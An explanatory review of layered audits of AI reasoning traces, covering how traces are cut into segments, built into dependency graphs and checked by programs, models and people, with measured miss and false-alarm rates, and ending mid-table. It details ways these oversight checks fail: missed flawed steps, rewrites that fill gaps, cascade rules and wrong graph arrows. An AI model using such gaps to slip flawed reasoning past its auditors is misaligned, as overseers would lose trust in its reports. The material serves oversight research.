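# Layered human audit of AI reasoning traces: checking segments and judging the whole

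## Reasoning traces and why they are checked in parts

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer, including any calls it makes to tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Developers train models to write traces mainly because doing so improves the answers, but other people can also inspect them. A layered audit inspects a trace by cutting it into segments, having a program, a model or a person judge each one, and combining the judgements into a verdict on the whole trace.

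### How long traces have become

Developers measure the length of a model's output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; four tokens make roughly three English words. On AIME, a US school mathematics competition, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports average outputs of 13,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 15,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One of DeepSeek's own models averaged 77,000 on programming contests.

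Models often answer more accurately when they reason at greater length, which is why reasoning traces keep getting longer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with an adjustable effort setting. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard contest problems, raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average response from 29,100 tokens to 86,100, and accuracy from 25% to 66%. A response of 86,100 tokens is about 65,000 words. A person reading at 240 words a minute would need four and a half hours to read it once, without checking anything.

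Models that work as agents, taking many actions in a row, write even more reasoning. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which sets game-programming tasks, mean reasoning per task rose from about 38,000 tokens at low effort to 189,000 at maximum, though the maximum setting solved one fewer task than the setting below it. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of simulated scientific discovery, reports means of 198,000 to 837,000 tokens per episode. Many traces are much shorter. The averages in *TRACE* (2026) range from about 500 to 5,200 tokens, and a patient expert could read a trace of that length in full.

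Reasoning traces are hard to check as well as slow to read. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe traces of tens to hundreds of interdependent steps, where one bad step can affect everything after it. They find that even strong models miss many of the defects when they judge alone. Dividing a trace into parts lets less expensive checkers take the easy ones, lets several auditors work at once, and ties each complaint to a place in the text. But auditors need access to the text to do this. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, it published the full proof but only an abridged version of the model's chain of thought.

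### A right answer by wrong steps

In ordinary use, nobody has an answer key, so auditors can't just check the final answer, although that would take far less work. Even with a key, a right answer can come from bad reasoning, as *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a medical case.

A 58-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. He weighs 85 kg, and his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is 1.4 mg/dL. His notes record hypertension and diabetes, and rule out heart failure, earlier stroke and vascular disease. The task is to compute his CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which uses eight rules to estimate stroke risk. Heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74 each add one point. An earlier stroke and an age of 75 or over each add two. The correct score is 2, one point each for hypertension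 and diabetes, so he should take a drug to prevent clots.

One trace takes the eight rules in turn, finds the relevant fact in the notes each time, and arrives at 2. The other trace also arrives at 2, by this route:

- For the rule on age 75 and over, it compares the patient's weight with 75, drops that, compares his creatinine with 75 instead, and adds nothing.
- It skips the rule on ages 65 to 74.
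- It infers hypertension from the raised creatinine, although the notes state the diagnosis outright.
- It handles vascular disease and sex in a single line where the procedure calls for two.

None of these errors offsets another, although Huang and colleagues write that they "happen to cancel out". Each one leaves this patient's score correct, so the running totals in the flawed and sound traces match at every line they share, and a program that checked only the sums would find nothing wrong. The four errors also differ in seriousness, since merging the last two rules breaks the procedure but introduces no false statement.

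The same faulty steps give wrong scores for other patients. If the man were 75, the correct score would be 4, and if he were 70, it would be 3, but the steps give 2 in both cases. If his creatinine were a normal 0.9, the inference that he has hypertension would fail, and the steps would give 1 instead of the correct 2.

This example is constructed and doesn't show how often such things happen. The most careful count comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 hard physics questions and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This is not exactly the number of invalid arguments, because a false step may play no part in reaching the answer, and the labelling rules let an unsupported but plausible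 claim stand.

Other estimates are higher. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of the traces with at least one bad step still ended in the right answer, compared with 22% (24 of 107) of the physics solutions with at least one bad step. In some of these GRACE traces, the model corrected its mistake along the way. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers, but it studied much weaker models and used its own scoring formula to decide which reasoning was flawed, so its numbers are weak evidence about frontier systems.

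An answer key can even distract from the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without a reference answer certified as correct. With the reference answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but did no better on solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. When the team gave seven of the models each solution's own wrong answer as the certified one, they flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the solutions than they had with the true answer. Much of the models' apparent checking of the reasoning was a comparison of the final answer with the key.

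### Correct, valid, faithful

An answer is correct if it matches the facts. A trace is valid if every segment the answer depends on is sound and those segments together establish the answer. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. People often confuse these properties, and the stroke case shows how one can hold without another.

The flawed trace reaches a correct answer but is not valid. It may well be faithful, if the model did infer hypertension from the creatinine. The sound trace is valid, but it would be unfaithful if the model had recognised a familiar textbook patient and written out the eight rules without using them to reach its answer. A reader cannot tell from the text alone how the model reached either answer.

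A single segment can also have a weaker property, local validity, which means that it follows from what it takes as given, whether or not that is true. "1.4 is below 75, so add nothing" is locally valid for a reader who accepts 1.4 as the patient's age. Similarly, a valid trace can give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. If a nurse had typed 58 as the age of an 85-year-old man, the careful trace would still give a score of 2, but his true score would be 4.

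The literature does not use "faithful" and "faithfulness" consistently. *GRACE* calls a step "faithful" if it agrees with the supplied documents. Huang and colleagues use "faithfulness" in one place for a match with the model's internal state and in another for a match between the reasoning and its stated conclusion. An auditor who reads segments can judge only the second of these two matches.

### From training signal to oversight

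Step-by-step labelling began as a way to train models. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school word problems to compare outcome supervision, which marks only the final answer, with process supervision, which marks each step. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, but to get the steps right as well, the models needed feedback on steps or a learned imitation of it. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied process supervision to harder competition mathematics and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on single steps of model-written solutions. They used it to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a new solution, and found that step labels were a stronger training signal than final-answer labels.

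Since then, researchers have built labelled datasets to test the checkers. Wang and colleagues use two of them, Hard2Verify and DeltaBench. Hard2Verify has 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. Each solution has about nine steps, about four of which people marked as wrong. DeltaBench has 1,236 records across science, coding and general reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) adds expert-annotated errors in medicine, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues object that most earlier experiments tested only whether a judge correctly accepted or rejected a solution. A judge can pass that test by rejecting a bad solution for a bad reason, and there is little basis for expecting the same judge to do well on harder material.

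Recchia and colleagues place this work under scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult or too costly for people to check directly. The layered audit is also a form of scalable oversight. It assumes that someone who cannot judge a 60,000-word argument can judge a paragraph of it, and that enough judgements of paragraphs can be combined into a judgement of the whole argument.

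### One trace through a layered audit

The fullest published design is TRUST, from a group at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Arizona State University and Columbia University. Huang, Tan and colleagues set out the core design in *TRUST* (2025), and their 2026 paper extends it to teams of agents and to other services. TRUST turns a trace into a dependency graph, which shows which segments rely on which others, with five levels from the overall goal down to single operations. Programs, models and human experts vote on the segments. Each auditor sees only fragments, so that nobody can copy the developer's full trace, and commits to a vote before seeing anyone else's. Auditors put down a deposit that they can lose for bad votes, and a blockchain records the outcome.

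The flawed stroke trace, for example, splits into seven segments, six that apply rules and one that gives the final score. Each segment goes to a tier, a class of auditors with similar reliability, cost and speed. A program can confirm that 1.4 is below 75 and that the points add up, but only a model or a person can notice that 1.4 is not an age. A doctor should judge whether raised creatinine is good enough evidence of hypertension. Passing a segment up to a more expensive tier in this way is called escalation. Huang and colleagues price a program's check at a cent or less, a model's at one to ten cents and a person's at one to ten dollars. The longest episodes in *Openhagen Worlds* cost about 53 cents each to generate, so a human verdict on one segment can cost more than generating the entire text.

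A committee of several auditors, each with one seat, votes on each segment. The segment passes if the votes in favour reach a quorum, which is about two thirds in TRUST. With three seats of equal weight, two auditors must vote in favour. Suppose the committees reject the age and hypertension segments and pass the other five.

The verdict on the trace depends on the rule for combining segments. Under TRUST's 2025 rule, a trace passes if a large enough share of the segment weight has passed. With equal weights, that share is five sevenths, or 71%, which clears a 70% threshold but not a 75% one. The 2026 paper recommends a threshold between 55% and 75%. It also sets out a stricter rule, under which every segment on the critical path, the chain that the final answer depends on, must pass. Both rejected segments feed the final score, so the trace fails under the stricter rule. Under either rule,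 no one votes on the omitted rule about ages 65 to 74, because no segment contains it.

### Two ways for an auditor to be wrong

An auditor's verdict on a segment has four possible outcomes.

| | Auditor passes it | Auditor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Segment is sound | Correct pass | False alarm |
| Segment is flawed | Miss | Correct rejection |

The miss rate is the probability that an auditor passes a flawed segment, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that an auditor rejects a sound one. A miss lets a flawed segment influence the verdict. A false alarm wastes the time of whoever rechecks the segment, or causes a good trace to be rejected.

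A model's miss rate and false-alarm rate can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on Hard2Verify, caught 62.5% of the flawed steps and missed 37.5%. When it flagged a step, it was right 82% of the time, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 10% given that dataset's mix of good and bad steps. Its error rate across all steps was about 22%, well below its miss rate and well above its false-alarm rate.

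The pooled figure also does not carry over to other traces, because Hard2Verify is unusually rich in errors, with about two steps in five flawed. If the same auditor, with the same two rates, checked a trace of 100 segments of which two were flawed, the overall error rate would fall to about 11%, because there would be few flaws to miss. The auditor would flag about eleven segments, and on average only one of them would be flawed. An auditor who passed every segment without reading would have an error rate of 2% on that trace, despite a miss rate of 100%.

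TRUST's formulas nonetheless give each tier a single error rate for both sound and flawed segments: zero for programs, 5% for models and 30% for people. They therefore assume that an auditor is as likely to miss a flaw as to raise a false alarm.

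## Dividing a trace into segments

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as one step of reasoning, according to *TRACES* (2026), which presents a method for stopping models from reasoning longer than they need to. The paper lists four kinds of methods in the literature for dividing a trace. The choice of method matters to an audit because auditors can judge only what is inside their segment, and every extra segment needs its own committee.

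### Cutting by length, by paragraph and by step

The simplest method cuts the raw text after every sentence, or after every fixed number of sentences. It needs no model and gives the same result every time, but an inference often runs over several sentences. In the hypertension segment of the flawed stroke trace, the model writes that the patient's creatinine is 1.4, that raised creatinine points to kidney disease, which often goes with hypertension, and that he probably has hypertension. Cutting at each sentence gives three segments. The first reads the notes correctly, and the second is acceptable medicine. The third contains the conclusion without the evidence, so its auditor cannot see that the diagnosis is a guess from a blood test.

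The amount of computation required can also determine how a trace is divided. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) caps each trace at 100 segments because its later calculations take a lot of compute. A trace of 140 paragraphs becomes 60 segments of one paragraph and 40 of two. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but it groups paragraphs without regard to their content.

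Most researchers split traces at paragraph breaks, according to Wang and colleagues. Reasoning models already put blank lines between their thoughts, so a program can find the breaks with very little computation. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which uses this method, acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for it. Some evidence comes from *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which sorts passages by the kind of mental process they contain. About 82% of paragraphs contained a single kind and 16% contained two. In a sample of 100 traces, switching from paragraphs to sentences raised the share of single-kind segments from 73% to 89%, but it also raised the number of segments per trace from 112 to 182. These results only weakly support using paragraphs in an audit, because a passage with one kind of process may still contain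 only part of an inference.

Splitting a trace at paragraph breaks works badly where prose and formulas alternate. *StepWiser* (2025) points out that these breaks can separate an explanation from its equation, so that one segment introduces a calculation and the next contains it. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by cutting only where a blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. A line that ends in a colon then stays with the equation below it.

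Cutting by logical step is meant to give every segment one complete inference. The usual way is to ask a language model to mark the boundaries. Wang and colleagues decided against this because a model may place the boundaries differently each time it runs and may change the wording as it copies. If the wording changes, the auditors judge sentences that the reasoning model never wrote. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) therefore requires that the segments, joined in order, reproduce the original trace character for character. A program can enforce that rule, but it does not ensure that the cuts fall in sensible places. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) also required verbatim segments for *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, and still had to discard some traces because of severe segmentation errors. An auditor who has to give a verdict on a particular trace cannot discard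 it.

*StepWiser* trains the reasoning model to mark its own steps as it writes, which produces fewer and more complete segments. In an audit, however, this would let the model being audited determine what each auditor sees.

A program can also approximate logical steps by searching for phrases that a model uses to move on to something new. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried this on 545 traces from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. 91.5% of the program's segments matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, and 8.4% would have needed further splitting to match. The mismatches were concentrated in a minority of traces, and in 79% of traces at most 5% of segments were mismatched. Because this compares two automatic methods, it doesn't show that either is right. Each reasoning model also needs its own list of phrases.

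### Cutting by phase

*Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides traces by phase of problem-solving. Its method, DLCoT, shortens long mathematical traces from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ so they can be used to train smaller models. A language model first divides the trace into a restatement of the problem, an exploration of approaches, a verification and a summary. The model then splits the exploration and the verification into steps, with few instructions on how to do so. DLCoT groups similar approaches and rates each one as correct, incomplete or erroneous. Finally, it deletes repeated approaches and lightly rewrites what remains so the text reads smoothly.

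The phases help a reader navigate a trace, but they are too uneven to serve as segments. Luo and colleagues found that about 85% of the exploration phase consists of the working itself, so most possible errors fall in one segment. The second split, which is only loosely instructed, then has to do nearly all the dividing, and it has the same weaknesses as any other segmentation by a model.

DLCoT also relies on knowing whether the final answer is correct, which auditors don't know. It rates an approach as erroneous if it leads to a wrong final answer, and Luo and colleagues kept only traces whose answers had passed an automatic check. *D-COT* (2026) adds that nobody has shown DLCoT to work outside mathematics.

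### The dependency graph

All of these methods produce a list of segments in the order the model wrote them. An auditor who finds an error also needs to know which later segments relied on it, and a dependency graph records this. To build the graph, a model reads the numbered segments and lists the earlier segments that each one depends on.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) makes "needs" precise by requiring a minimal set of dependencies. If any one of them were removed, the segment would no longer follow from the others and the original problem. A segment that only reads a fact from the supplied documents, such as "type 2 diabetes" from the notes in the stroke case, has no dependencies. The final score in that case depends on all the points awarded before it.

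Huang and colleagues add a hierarchy. Every node in a TRUST graph belongs to one of five levels:

- **Goal:** the problem and what would count as solving it.
- **Strategy:** a general approach, such as "use integration by parts".
- **Tactic:** a specific way to carry out the strategy.
- **Step:** a self-contained piece of reasoning with clear inputs and outputs. Most judgements about meaning happen at this level.
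- **Operation:** a single calculation, tool call or run of some code, which a program can check.

Arrows may stay on one level or lead down, but never up. This suits a solution that follows a plan, but not one where the model changes its strategy after a calculation gives an unsatisfactory result, because the graph would need an arrow from an operation up to a strategy.

The arrows come in five types. The 2025 version of TRUST also mentions "refines" and "exemplifies", which the 2026 version drops.

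- **Decomposes to** links a node to the parts that carry it out.
- **Depends on** links a result to a later node that cannot be valid without it. Despite the name, the arrow runs from the earlier node to the later one.
- **Enables** is a weaker link, for context that helps a later node without being logically necessary to it.
- **Validates** marks a passage where the model checks its own earlier work.
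- **Contradicts** marks two nodes that cannot both be true. A trace with an unresolved contradiction fails.

TRUST builds the graph in five stages. First, a language model sorts the problem, the trace and the answer into the five levels. Second, TRUST divides each level into segments and rates each segment as easy, medium or hard, using signs such as formal notation and the need for specialist knowledge. Third, it looks for the arrows, using grammar, references to earlier text and phrases such as "therefore" or "let me verify". Fourth, it assigns auditors: programs for operations, models for easy and medium steps, people for hard steps, and models or people for everything above the step level. Fifth, it checks that the graph has no loops, every node can be reached from the goal, every branch ends in a step or an operation, and no node stands alone. These last checks cover only the shape of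 the graph, so a graph with a missing or invented arrow can pass them all.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the result with the integral of x²eˣ. The solution applies integration by parts twice, using the rule that ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du.

| Node | Level | Content | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Goal | Compute ∫x²eˣ dx | Model |
| v1 | Strategy | Integrate by parts twice, since x² needs two reductions | Model |
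| v2 | Tactic | First round: u = x², dv = eˣ dx | Model |
| v3 | Tactic | Second round: u = 2x, dv = eˣ dx | Model |
| v4 | Step | For the first round, du = 2x dx and v = eˣ | Program |
| v5 | Step | The formula gives x²eˣ − ∫2xeˣ dx | Model |
| v6 | Step | For the second round, du = 2 dx and v = eˣ | Program |
| v7 | Step | The formula gives 2xeˣ − ∫2eˣ dx | Model |
| v8 | Operation | ∫2eˣ dx = 2eˣ + C | Program |
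| v9 | Operation | Combined: x²eˣ − 2xeˣ + 2eˣ + C | Program |
| v10 | Operation | Differentiate the answer to check it | Program |

The goal v0 decomposes to v1, v1 to v2, and v2 to v4. The first tactic, v2, enables the second, v3. The formula in v5 depends on the derivatives in v4. Node v10 has a "validates" arrow because it tests the result against the original problem. Programs can check their five nodes immediately while models work on the other six.

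The example does not quite follow the published rules. Nodes v4 and v6 are steps, which models or people should check, but Huang and colleagues assign them to programs. This is sensible because finding the derivative of x² is mechanical, but it means that a node's level does not determine who should check it. Programs also check only five of the eleven nodes (45%), although Huang and colleagues expect them to handle 60% to 70% of nodes in general.

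The problem is also unusually easy to audit because differentiating the answer gives back x²eˣ. Verdict v10 alone therefore establishes that the answer is right, and the other ten verdicts matter only to someone who wants to know whether the steps leading to it were sound. For the stroke score, no single verdict confirms the answer on its own.

### What a verdict means after an earlier error

An auditor needs a rule for segments that build on an earlier error. Suppose another trace about the same stroke patient, who is 58 and has hypertension and diabetes, misreads his age. The trace has four steps and ends with a score of 3 instead of 2.

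| Step | Strict rule | Local validity with inherited errors | Cascade marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient is 68, so age adds 1 point. | Wrong | Wrong | Rejected |
| 2. The notes record hypertension, which adds 1 point. | Right | Right | Passed |
| 3. So far he has 1 point for age and 1 for hypertension. | Wrong | Right | Inherited failure, unchecked |
| 4. Diabetes adds 1 point, so the score is 3. | Wrong | Wrong | Inherited failure, unchecked |

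The strict rule comes from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which marks a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one, as in a mathematics competition where only a fully correct solution gets full marks. This helps explain why so many steps in the dataset count as wrong, since one early mistake can make every step that depends on it wrong too. It also means that some of the steps marked wrong that Claude Opus 4.6 missed may have been sound inferences from an earlier mistake.

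Zhao and colleagues are more lenient. They count step 3 as right because it only restates the reasoning so far. They count step 4 as wrong because it uses the mistaken age point as a premise for a conclusion, and they give it the same error type as the original misreading. It can be hard to tell a restatement from a use. If step 3 had read "so he already has 2 points", two careful annotators might well disagree about it.

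When step 1 fails in TRUST's graph, every node that depends on it automatically gets the label "invalid cascade", and nobody checks those nodes. This saves money and attributes the failure to the step where the error began. But if the auditors wrongly rejected step 1, steps 3 and 4 fail too, without anyone having read them. Cascade marking can also hide a second mistake. If step 4 had added the three points and got 4, no auditor would have noticed. The hidden mistake does little harm if the model then rewrites everything downstream of the failure, as Huang and colleagues propose, but anyone counting the model's errors would miss it.

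For teams of AI agents, Huang and colleagues use a different rule. A node gets the cascade label only if it fails its own check, and a node that passes counts as valid even when its input was bad. An auditor who judged step 4 only on whether it follows from its input would pass it, since one point each for age, hypertension and diabetes adds up to 3. Three of the four steps, or 75%, would then pass, which is enough to clear any threshold in the range that Huang and colleagues recommend for a whole trace, even though the score is wrong.

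Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) avoid much of the problem in *OPV* by asking annotators to find only the first wrong step. The annotators also let a "flawed but tolerable" step pass if two or three sentences would repair it. Pandit and colleagues, by contrast, give no credit for a claim without sufficient support.

An auditor who sees only step 4 cannot apply either the strict rule or Zhao and colleagues' rule, because both require knowing that step 1 was wrong. In a layered audit, it is more practical to ask each auditor only whether the segment follows from what it takes as given, and then have a program carry failures forward along the arrows. The result therefore depends on the arrows being correct. Every segment gets its own verdict, so auditors can still find a second mistake, but this takes more checks than TRUST's cascade.

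### When the graph is wrong

The flawed stroke trace has two plausible dependency graphs. If each of its six rule segments only awards points, none of them depends on another, and the final score depends on all six. But the trace also keeps a running total, and each new total is calculated from the previous one. If the segments include these totals, they form a chain that starts with the age rule.

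Suppose again that the committees reject the age and hypertension segments. With separate rule segments, cascade marking also fails the final score, so four of the seven segments pass. In the chain, the rejected age segment invalidates everything after it, and none of the seven pass. The text and the auditors' votes are the same in both cases.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, measured how well people and models draw such graphs. Their scheme has eight node types and 14 arrow types. Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each trace. They agreed closely, scoring 0.89 for the node types and 0.92 for the arrows on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, everyone worked from cuts that one person had made beforehand, so these scores don't measure whether people agree on where to cut.

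Models did much worse on the arrows than on the node types. Measured against the human graphs, the best model for node types had an F1 score of 0.865, and the best for arrows had 0.646. For arrows, F1 combines the share of the model's arrows that are right with the share of the right arrows that it found. If these two shares were equal, about a third of the model's arrows would be wrong and about a third of the right ones would be missing. Some of these errors are only in the arrow's type, which would matter less for carrying failures forward.

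Lee and colleagues also corrected 30 automatic graphs by hand, and the arrows scored 0.869 against the corrected versions. People editing a draft probably leave in some arrows they would not have drawn themselves, so the lower score seems a better guide to what a model can do unaided.

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn 750 diagnostic traces into graphs, all of which came out in the required format. The study's author, a physician, compared 30 of the graphs with their source texts and found that they captured 94.8% of the explicit reasoning relationships. That figure does not account for any relationships the model invented. When Claude Opus 4.7 redrew 20 of the graphs, the average similarity between the two models' versions was only 0.593, so a trace could pass or fail depending on which model drew its graph.

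### Abandoned attempts and clean rewrites

Raw traces contain many harmless errors because a reasoning model tries an approach, finds a problem and tries another. Lee and colleagues found that models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and a complete answer about six times. Where a model explicitly corrected itself, 64% of the original statements were right, compared with 84% of the replacements.

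Some false statements in a trace are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false and shows that it leads to a contradiction. In a search through cases, it assumes each possibility in turn. An auditor who sees a segment of such an argument without the assumption may reject a valid step.

Of the steps that Lee and colleagues' automatic judge marked as wrong, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. An audit that required every segment to pass would therefore reject many good traces. The 79.6% may be too high, though, because a model generated the graphs that connect the steps. If it misses a connection, an error that affected the answer can look like one that was abandoned.

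One remedy is to leave abandoned attempts out of the graph. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, instructs its graph-building model to follow the trace's final conclusion and ignore false starts. The model must also preserve any gaps in the argument and not supply missing proofs.

Wu and colleagues rewrite the trace before anyone checks it. A language model turns the raw reasoning into a clean solution, keeping the steps that contribute to the result and dropping failed attempts and repeated calculations. A second model, the verifier, then outputs the number of the first wrong step in the clean solution, or −1 if it finds none. The clean solutions in their test set average about seven steps, while the raw QwQ traces on AIME problems that Lee and colleagues studied average 456 nodes. The clean solutions are short enough for human experts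 to check in full, and Wu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 expert annotations this way.

However, the verdict applies to the rewritten solution, and rewriting can change important parts of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues first tried the summaries that reasoning models write by default at the end of their thinking, but these left out crucial steps, even with better instructions. They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the full reasoning and told it to keep all calculations and case distinctions.

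Their published instructions also have two problems. They describe the text to be rewritten as a "standard solution", which suggests to the model that it is correct. They require a version with no logical gaps but forbid new content, and the model cannot do both if the original argument has a gap. If it fills the gap, the auditors will approve a step that the original trace never justified.

The flawed stroke trace shows how easily this could happen. Its age segment correctly extracts the patient's age, 58, but then confuses it with his weight and creatinine. A model tidying the segment could reasonably treat the confusion as one more abandoned attempt and write only "the patient is 58, which is below 75, so add nothing", and that version would pass.

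Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on how often poor summaries mislead the verifier. They ran it on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set, using the existing summaries to save money, and it flagged 53,700 of them. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and found that six were correct. In two of the six, the summary had introduced a gap that was not in the original reasoning. Because the experts reviewed only flagged solutions, they could not have found cases where the summary corrected a real error and the verifier therefore passed the solution.

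## What programs and models can check, and when a person is called

After cutting a trace into segments, an audit needs an auditor for each one. Huang and colleagues sort the auditors in TRUST into three tiers:

| Tier | Error rate | Malicious share | Cost per check | Time per check | Share of segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0 | 0 | $0.001 to $0.01 | under 0.1 seconds | 60% to 70% |
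| Models | about 5% | 0 | $0.01 to $0.10 | 1 to 5 seconds | 25% to 35% |
| People | about 30% | up to 10% | $1 to $10 | minutes to hours | 5% to 10% |

The error rates are assumptions. Huang and colleagues call the figures for models and people "empirical" but give no data with them, and they say that programs make no errors "by construction".

Even on these figures, people account for most of the cost. Suppose 65 of 100 segments go to programs, 28 to models and seven to people, with one auditor each. The seven human verdicts cost at least $7, and the other 93 cost at most $3.45 in total. People also determine the speed. Huang and colleagues estimate that about 90% of cases need no person and finish in under ten seconds. That may hold for single segments, but if one segment in 20 goes to a person and these segments are distributed at random, more than 99% of 100-segment traces will contain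 at least one. The true share would be lower because hard segments probably cluster in hard traces, but a long trace will rarely avoid human review.

The hardest segments go to people, who have the highest error rate of any tier. If the 5% error rate for models and the 30% rate for people applied to the same segments, passing a segment from a model to a person would make the verdict less reliable. The arrangement makes sense only if models err on much more than 5% of the segments that people receive, and TRUST's formulas don't include a separate model error rate for those segments.

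### What a program can settle

A program can redo a sum, run a piece of code or solve an equation, and it gives the same result every time. It can also keep track of what a model's reasoning has established and compare that with the final answer. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues give an example of a mismatch in *SymStep* (2026), a method for solving logic puzzles. A model working out people's drinks and jobs establishes that Adam is the engineer, but its final answer lists him as the teacher.

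SymStep prevents such slips by making the model state one claim at a time, such as "Alice has the cat". A program keeps a list of the values still possible for each person. When it receives the claim about Alice, it removes the cat from everyone else's list and fills in any value that has become the only one left. If the claim would leave somebody with no possible pet, the program rejects it and reports the contradiction.

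This tests only whether a claim is consistent with earlier ones. If the clues allow Alice either the cat or the fish, and the model picks the cat for no reason, the program accepts the claim, a limitation Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor usually needs a stronger test of whether the segment follows from what came before. Checking also accounts for only part of SymStep's results. With both checking and hints about which unknown to tackle next, the method solved 97% of 35 hard puzzles, while ordinary step-by-step prompting solved none. When the team tested the two components separately, hints alone solved every puzzle and checking alone solved 72%.

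Even for routine calculations, a program's error rate as a checker is slightly above zero. A typical computer algebra system simplifies (x − 3)/(x − 3) to 1, although the fraction has no value when x is 3. A trace that loses a solution by dividing by x − 3 could therefore pass the check. Similarly, code that passes its tests may fail on other inputs.

A more serious problem arises before the program runs, when somebody turns the segment into a question the program can answer. If the question for the flawed stroke trace is whether 1.4 is below 75, the age segment will always pass.

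Formal proof is the strongest kind of program check. The author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The check fails if the proof has a gap, even one that a human reader might accept.

Suppose a model writes a Lean proof that a new algorithm solves a scheduling problem quickly. Lean can check whether the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but not whether that theorem matches what computer scientists would mean by the claim. That depends on how the Lean text defines the problem, an algorithm and running time. For instance, if a definition let an algorithm do unlimited arithmetic in a single step, Lean could accept a valid proof of a much less interesting theorem. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually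 far shorter than the proof.

Most reasoning traces are in ordinary prose, and translating them into Lean would take a lot of work and may not always be possible. The translation could also repair or distort the argument, just as a clean rewrite can. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules, checks each one, and converts the results into verdicts on the original steps. This gives the proof more structure but doesn't provide the certainty of a Lean check.

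### How often models miss flawed steps

Models have to check whatever programs cannot. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on Hard2Verify, their set of 1,860 steps from solutions to olympiad-level problems. Twenty-three were general-purpose language models instructed to judge each step, and six were process reward models. The results below include the strongest and weakest models by their main score, which combines the share of sound steps passed with the share of flawed steps caught.

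| Model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (strongest) | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B (weakest) | 93% | 25% |

Most weak models failed by passing nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B passed 98% of the sound steps and 90% of the flawed ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was sound. The weakest process reward model rejected sound steps more often than flawed ones.

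Pandit and colleagues found that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted claims with only partial support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an equality held in general but had proved it only at a single point. The human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B passed it without mentioning the generalisation. Models that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher as checkers, so a model may need some minimum ability to solve a problem before it can check a solution.

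An auditor's miss rate also depends on which model wrote the trace. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes most often in Sonnet's solutions, and GPT-5 and Gemini caught them least often in Gemini's. A miss rate measured on a weak model's traces will therefore probably understate the miss rate on a strong model's traces.

These results make TRUST's 5% look optimistic. GPT-5's false-alarm rate is close to 5%, but its miss rate is about four times that. Huang and colleagues also have much smaller auditors in mind, such as versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained for auditing. Without such training, two models of about that size, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, missed 62% and 87% of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify. The comparison is not quite fair to TRUST, because its 5% is for "standard reasoning tasks" rather than olympiad proofs, and Hard2Verify's strict rule also counts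 a step as flawed if it only inherits an earlier error. Still, training would have to improve these models greatly to bring their miss rates close to 5% on difficult material.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to judge 888 AI-written undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs that experts had already assessed. Each verdict covered a whole proof.

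| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Miss rate if the reason must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|
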